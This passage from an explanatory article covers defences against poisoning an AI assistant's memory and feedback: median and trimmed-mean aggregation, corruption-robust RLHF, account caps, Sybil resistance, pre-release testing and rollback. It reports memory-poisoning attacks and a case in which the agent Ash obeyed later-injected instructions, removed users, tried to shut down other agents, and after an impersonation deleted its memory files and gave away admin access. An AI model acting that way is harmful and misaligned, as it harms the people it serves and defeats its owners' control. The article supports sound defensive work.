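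An attacker doesn't need an account, because assistants also read emails, web pages and the output of other programs, any of which may contain text that ends up in memory. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems by adding malicious text to one such input and letting the agent continue working. All five were vulnerable. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), outside content caused ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store false memories about their users, and protective instructions in the prompt worked inconsistently.

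*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents are easier to poison if they save and retrieve memories more readily. An assistant that readily remembers corrections is more convenient for Ana, Ben and Chloe, but also easier for an attacker to poison.

A note can also become dangerous after someone has approved it. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher called Negev persuaded Ash, the agent that had reset its own email account, to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but Negev could still edit the document and later added harmful instructions. Ash refused them about half the time, but always gave in eventually as Negev reworded them. It removed people from the server and tried to make other agents shut down. If Ash had saved the approved text instead of a link, the later edits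 would not have taken effect.

### When one person has most of the accounts

The median limits how far a few extreme requests can move a shared setting. Suppose eleven employees ask for reports of 200, 220, 240 and so on up to 400 words, and a saboteur then opens fake accounts that all ask for 5,000. With an even number of accounts, the median is the average of the middle two requests.

| Fake accounts | Share of all accounts | Median | Mean |
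|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 300 | 300 |
| 1 | 8% | 310 | 692 |
| 5 | 31% | 350 | 1,769 |
| 10 | 48% | 400 | 2,538 |
| 12 | 52% | 5,000 | 2,752 |

With ten fake accounts, the median is still a length that some employee wants. With twelve, the saboteur controls more than half the accounts and can set the median to any length, so the median does worse than the mean.

Below that point, the median stays within the range of honest requests, but if that range is wide, a saboteur can still move the median a long way. When Ana, Ben and Chloe are the only honest users, two fake accounts (40% of the total) raise the median from 250 to 900 words.

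A *trimmed mean* discards a fixed share of the requests at each end and averages the rest. If the office trims 20% from each end, rounding down, two fake accounts move the average only to 320 words. Five fake accounts make up more than the trimmed share, so the average jumps to 1,264. Trimming more gives better protection but ignores more of the honest people who have unusual needs.

No rule can reliably work out what the real users want from the requests alone. Suppose that in each of two offices, 60 accounts ask for short reports and 40 ask for long ones, but the 60 are fake in one office and the 40 are fake in the other. The requests are identical, so any rule that uses only them will treat both offices the same way, even though their real employees want opposite things. The system needs other information, such as who controls each account.

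### Training that expects some bad feedback

*Corruption-robust RLHF* applies a similar idea to comparisons between replies. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat corrupted comparisons as rare outliers. In simplified form, the reward model minimises the total of

$$-\log\sigma(r_c - r_r + \delta_i) + \lambda|\delta_i|$$

over all comparisons. As before, $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and the rejected reply. The extra number $\delta_i$ lets the model explain away comparison $i$ without changing either score. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages it from doing this often.

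Their guarantee requires the number of corrupted comparisons to grow more slowly than the dataset. For example, 100 of 10,000 comparisons might be corrupted, but only 1,000 of a million, so the share falls from 1% to 0.1%. An attacker who always supplies 1% of the feedback breaks this assumption.

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows a fixed share of the data to be corrupt. One of its methods fits a reward model, sets aside the comparisons that fit worst, refits the model to the rest, and repeats. If the share is 5%, the method leaves out 50 of every 1,000 comparisons. The designers have to know the share in advance, or at least choose a safe estimate.

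This method can wrongly classify Chloe as an attacker. Suppose Ana and Ben supply 950 comparisons that favour short reports, and Chloe supplies 50 that favour long ones. Hers fit worst, so the method discards all 50 and produces a model that fits the remaining data very well.

It may also miss a real attack. The proofs assume that the data covers the relevant behaviour well. If an attacker supplies all the feedback about an obscure supplier, no honest comparisons contradict the false ones.

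For systems that learn while in use, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) gives less weight to comparisons on matters the system knows little about. This limits how much a hostile answer can change the model where honest evidence is scarce. It also makes the system slower to learn from honest people who raise a new subject.

In their setting, an attacker can reverse at most $C$ answers over $K$ rounds, and the system has to know an upper limit on $C$. The regret is then roughly

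$$\sqrt{K/\alpha} + C/\alpha$$

leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and smaller terms. The system tries to improve its average result over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, so $\alpha = 1$ means that it considers all of them. With 10,000 rounds and 100 reversed answers, the formula gives 200 for $\alpha = 1$. With 1,000 reversed answers, it gives 1,100. If the system concentrates on the worst 5% of cases, 100 reversed answers are enough to raise it to about 2,450, because an attacker does more damage by corrupting the few cases that count.

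In simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently reduced losses compared with a robust method that lacked it. But the attacker in this model can only reverse answers, while the user in *LLM Hypnosis* also chooses the questions. All three methods also assume that honest feedback reflects a single correct set of preferences, so they can't distinguish lies from sincere disagreement.

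### Caps and identity checks

A cap on each account's feedback is easier to explain, but it should be a fixed number, not a percentage. A 1% cap would let one account supply 20 items out of 2,000, but 10,000 out of a million, which is 50 times the number of poisoned items Hillel and colleagues used in their main experiments.

If each account can contribute at most five items to a training round, an attacker needs 40 accounts to supply 200. The cap should also count earlier rounds, or one patient person could supply the same 200 items over 40 rounds. It would also restrict people like Chloe, who may have good reasons to send many corrections.

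Caps are useless if accounts are free, because one person can open many under false identities. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*. An office can largely prevent it by tying each account to an employee's login. A public chatbot could require a phone number or a payment, but if that made each account cost $10, 40 accounts would still cost only $400. A company that wanted to spread false news about a competitor could easily afford that. Stricter checks would exclude people who can't prove their identity or have good reasons to hide it.

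The system also has to check identity every time it matters. Someone changed their display name to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and gave Ash orders. Ash noticed the trick in a channel where it had already dealt with that person, because their user ID hadn't changed. But when the person opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the name. Shapira and colleagues report that it then deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access. Software that compared user IDs in every channel would have caught this.

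Identity checks make it harder for one person to pose as a crowd, but they don't show whether anyone is acting in good faith. Even perfect checks can't stop 40 real people from working together, or one person from using a colleague's stolen account.

### Testing before an update goes live

A system can collect feedback, train a new version and compare it with the old one before anybody uses it, instead of learning from each correction immediately. The comparison can reveal an attack only if the tests cover whatever the attacker changed.

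A general test probably won't detect poisoning. The models in *LLM Hypnosis* scored as well on general knowledge after poisoning as before, and backdoored models behave normally until the trigger appears. If poisoning affects one question in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of including an affected question.

Drawing the test questions from the subjects of the new feedback is more efficient. Suppose a tenth of that feedback is poisoned and the new version gives the false answer 65% of the time when a test concerns the poisoned subject. Each test has a 6.5% chance of revealing the problem, and 50 tests have about a 97% chance of revealing it at least once. The tests should include both multiple-choice and open-ended questions, because the false claim about the animal appeared mostly in multiple-choice answers and the insecure code appeared in both kinds.

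Someone also has to recognise the wrong answer, and OpenAI's trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o showed that this person shouldn't be one of the people who gave the feedback. A secret trigger is even harder to find because testers don't know which phrase to try.

The delay also holds up honest corrections. If updates go out once a month, a correction to a dangerous instruction may wait for weeks unless someone can approve it sooner, but attackers will also claim that their corrections are urgent.

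### Going back to an earlier version

*Rollback* means restoring a saved copy of the system. Someone has to notice the attack and work out roughly when it began, but they don't have to identify which feedback was poisoned.

Suppose an assistant receives 2,000 corrections a week, and the office using it discovers the poisoned corrections six weeks after the last clean copy. Restoring that copy would remove 200 poisoned corrections and 11,800 honest ones. If the office had kept a record of where each correction came from, it could add back the ones it still trusts. Otherwise, it would have to ask people to repeat their corrections or accept the loss.

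Saved copies need protection from the assistant. Ash could delete its own memory files, so a backup in the same folder would have been no safer. Rollback can't undo what the poisoned version has already done, such as sending a false figure to a client. Rollback is most useful alongside delayed updates, which may catch the problem before it causes harm.

### Honest people who look like attackers

Most of these defences flag feedback that is unusual, repeated or hard to reconcile with everyone else's. Chloe's feedback may be all three, especially if she is the only one who knows what the auditors require.

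Attackers are rare, so even a fairly accurate filter will mostly flag honest people. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, including 10 attackers and 500 honest people with unusual views. A filter flags nine of the attackers, 30% of the people with unusual views and 1% of everyone else. Of the 254 people it flags, 245 are honest, including 150 with unusual views. If the service discards all their feedback, it loses the views of nearly a third of the honest people with unusual views to stop nine attackers.

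A system may not be able to tell from a correction's content whether the person giving it is hostile. In one test in *No Attacker Needed*, a user approved of an assistant leaving out messages with links when it counted people's activity, because such messages are usually automated. When somebody else later asked for a ranking by total messages, the assistant again left out messages with links and got the ranking wrong. An attacker who wanted false rankings could have given the same feedback, but Yang and colleagues designed this case to involve no attacker.

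The age of accounts and the wording of their feedback can help a system spot an attack. Forty accounts opened on the same day that all use the same wording are more suspicious than one long-standing employee who keeps asking for 900 words. But honest people also organise. A patients' group might ask its members to correct a chatbot's advice about their illness, and their feedback would arrive in a burst with similar wording. If they are right and the system treats them as attackers, it will ignore people who know the illness well and keep giving wrong and possibly dangerous advice.

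It is safer to keep suspicious feedback out of shared learning while a person reviews it, and to tell whoever gave it that this is happening. The assistant can still follow a harmless request, such as Chloe's, in her own reports. But if she is right about the auditors, every other report will stay too short until someone reads her explanation.
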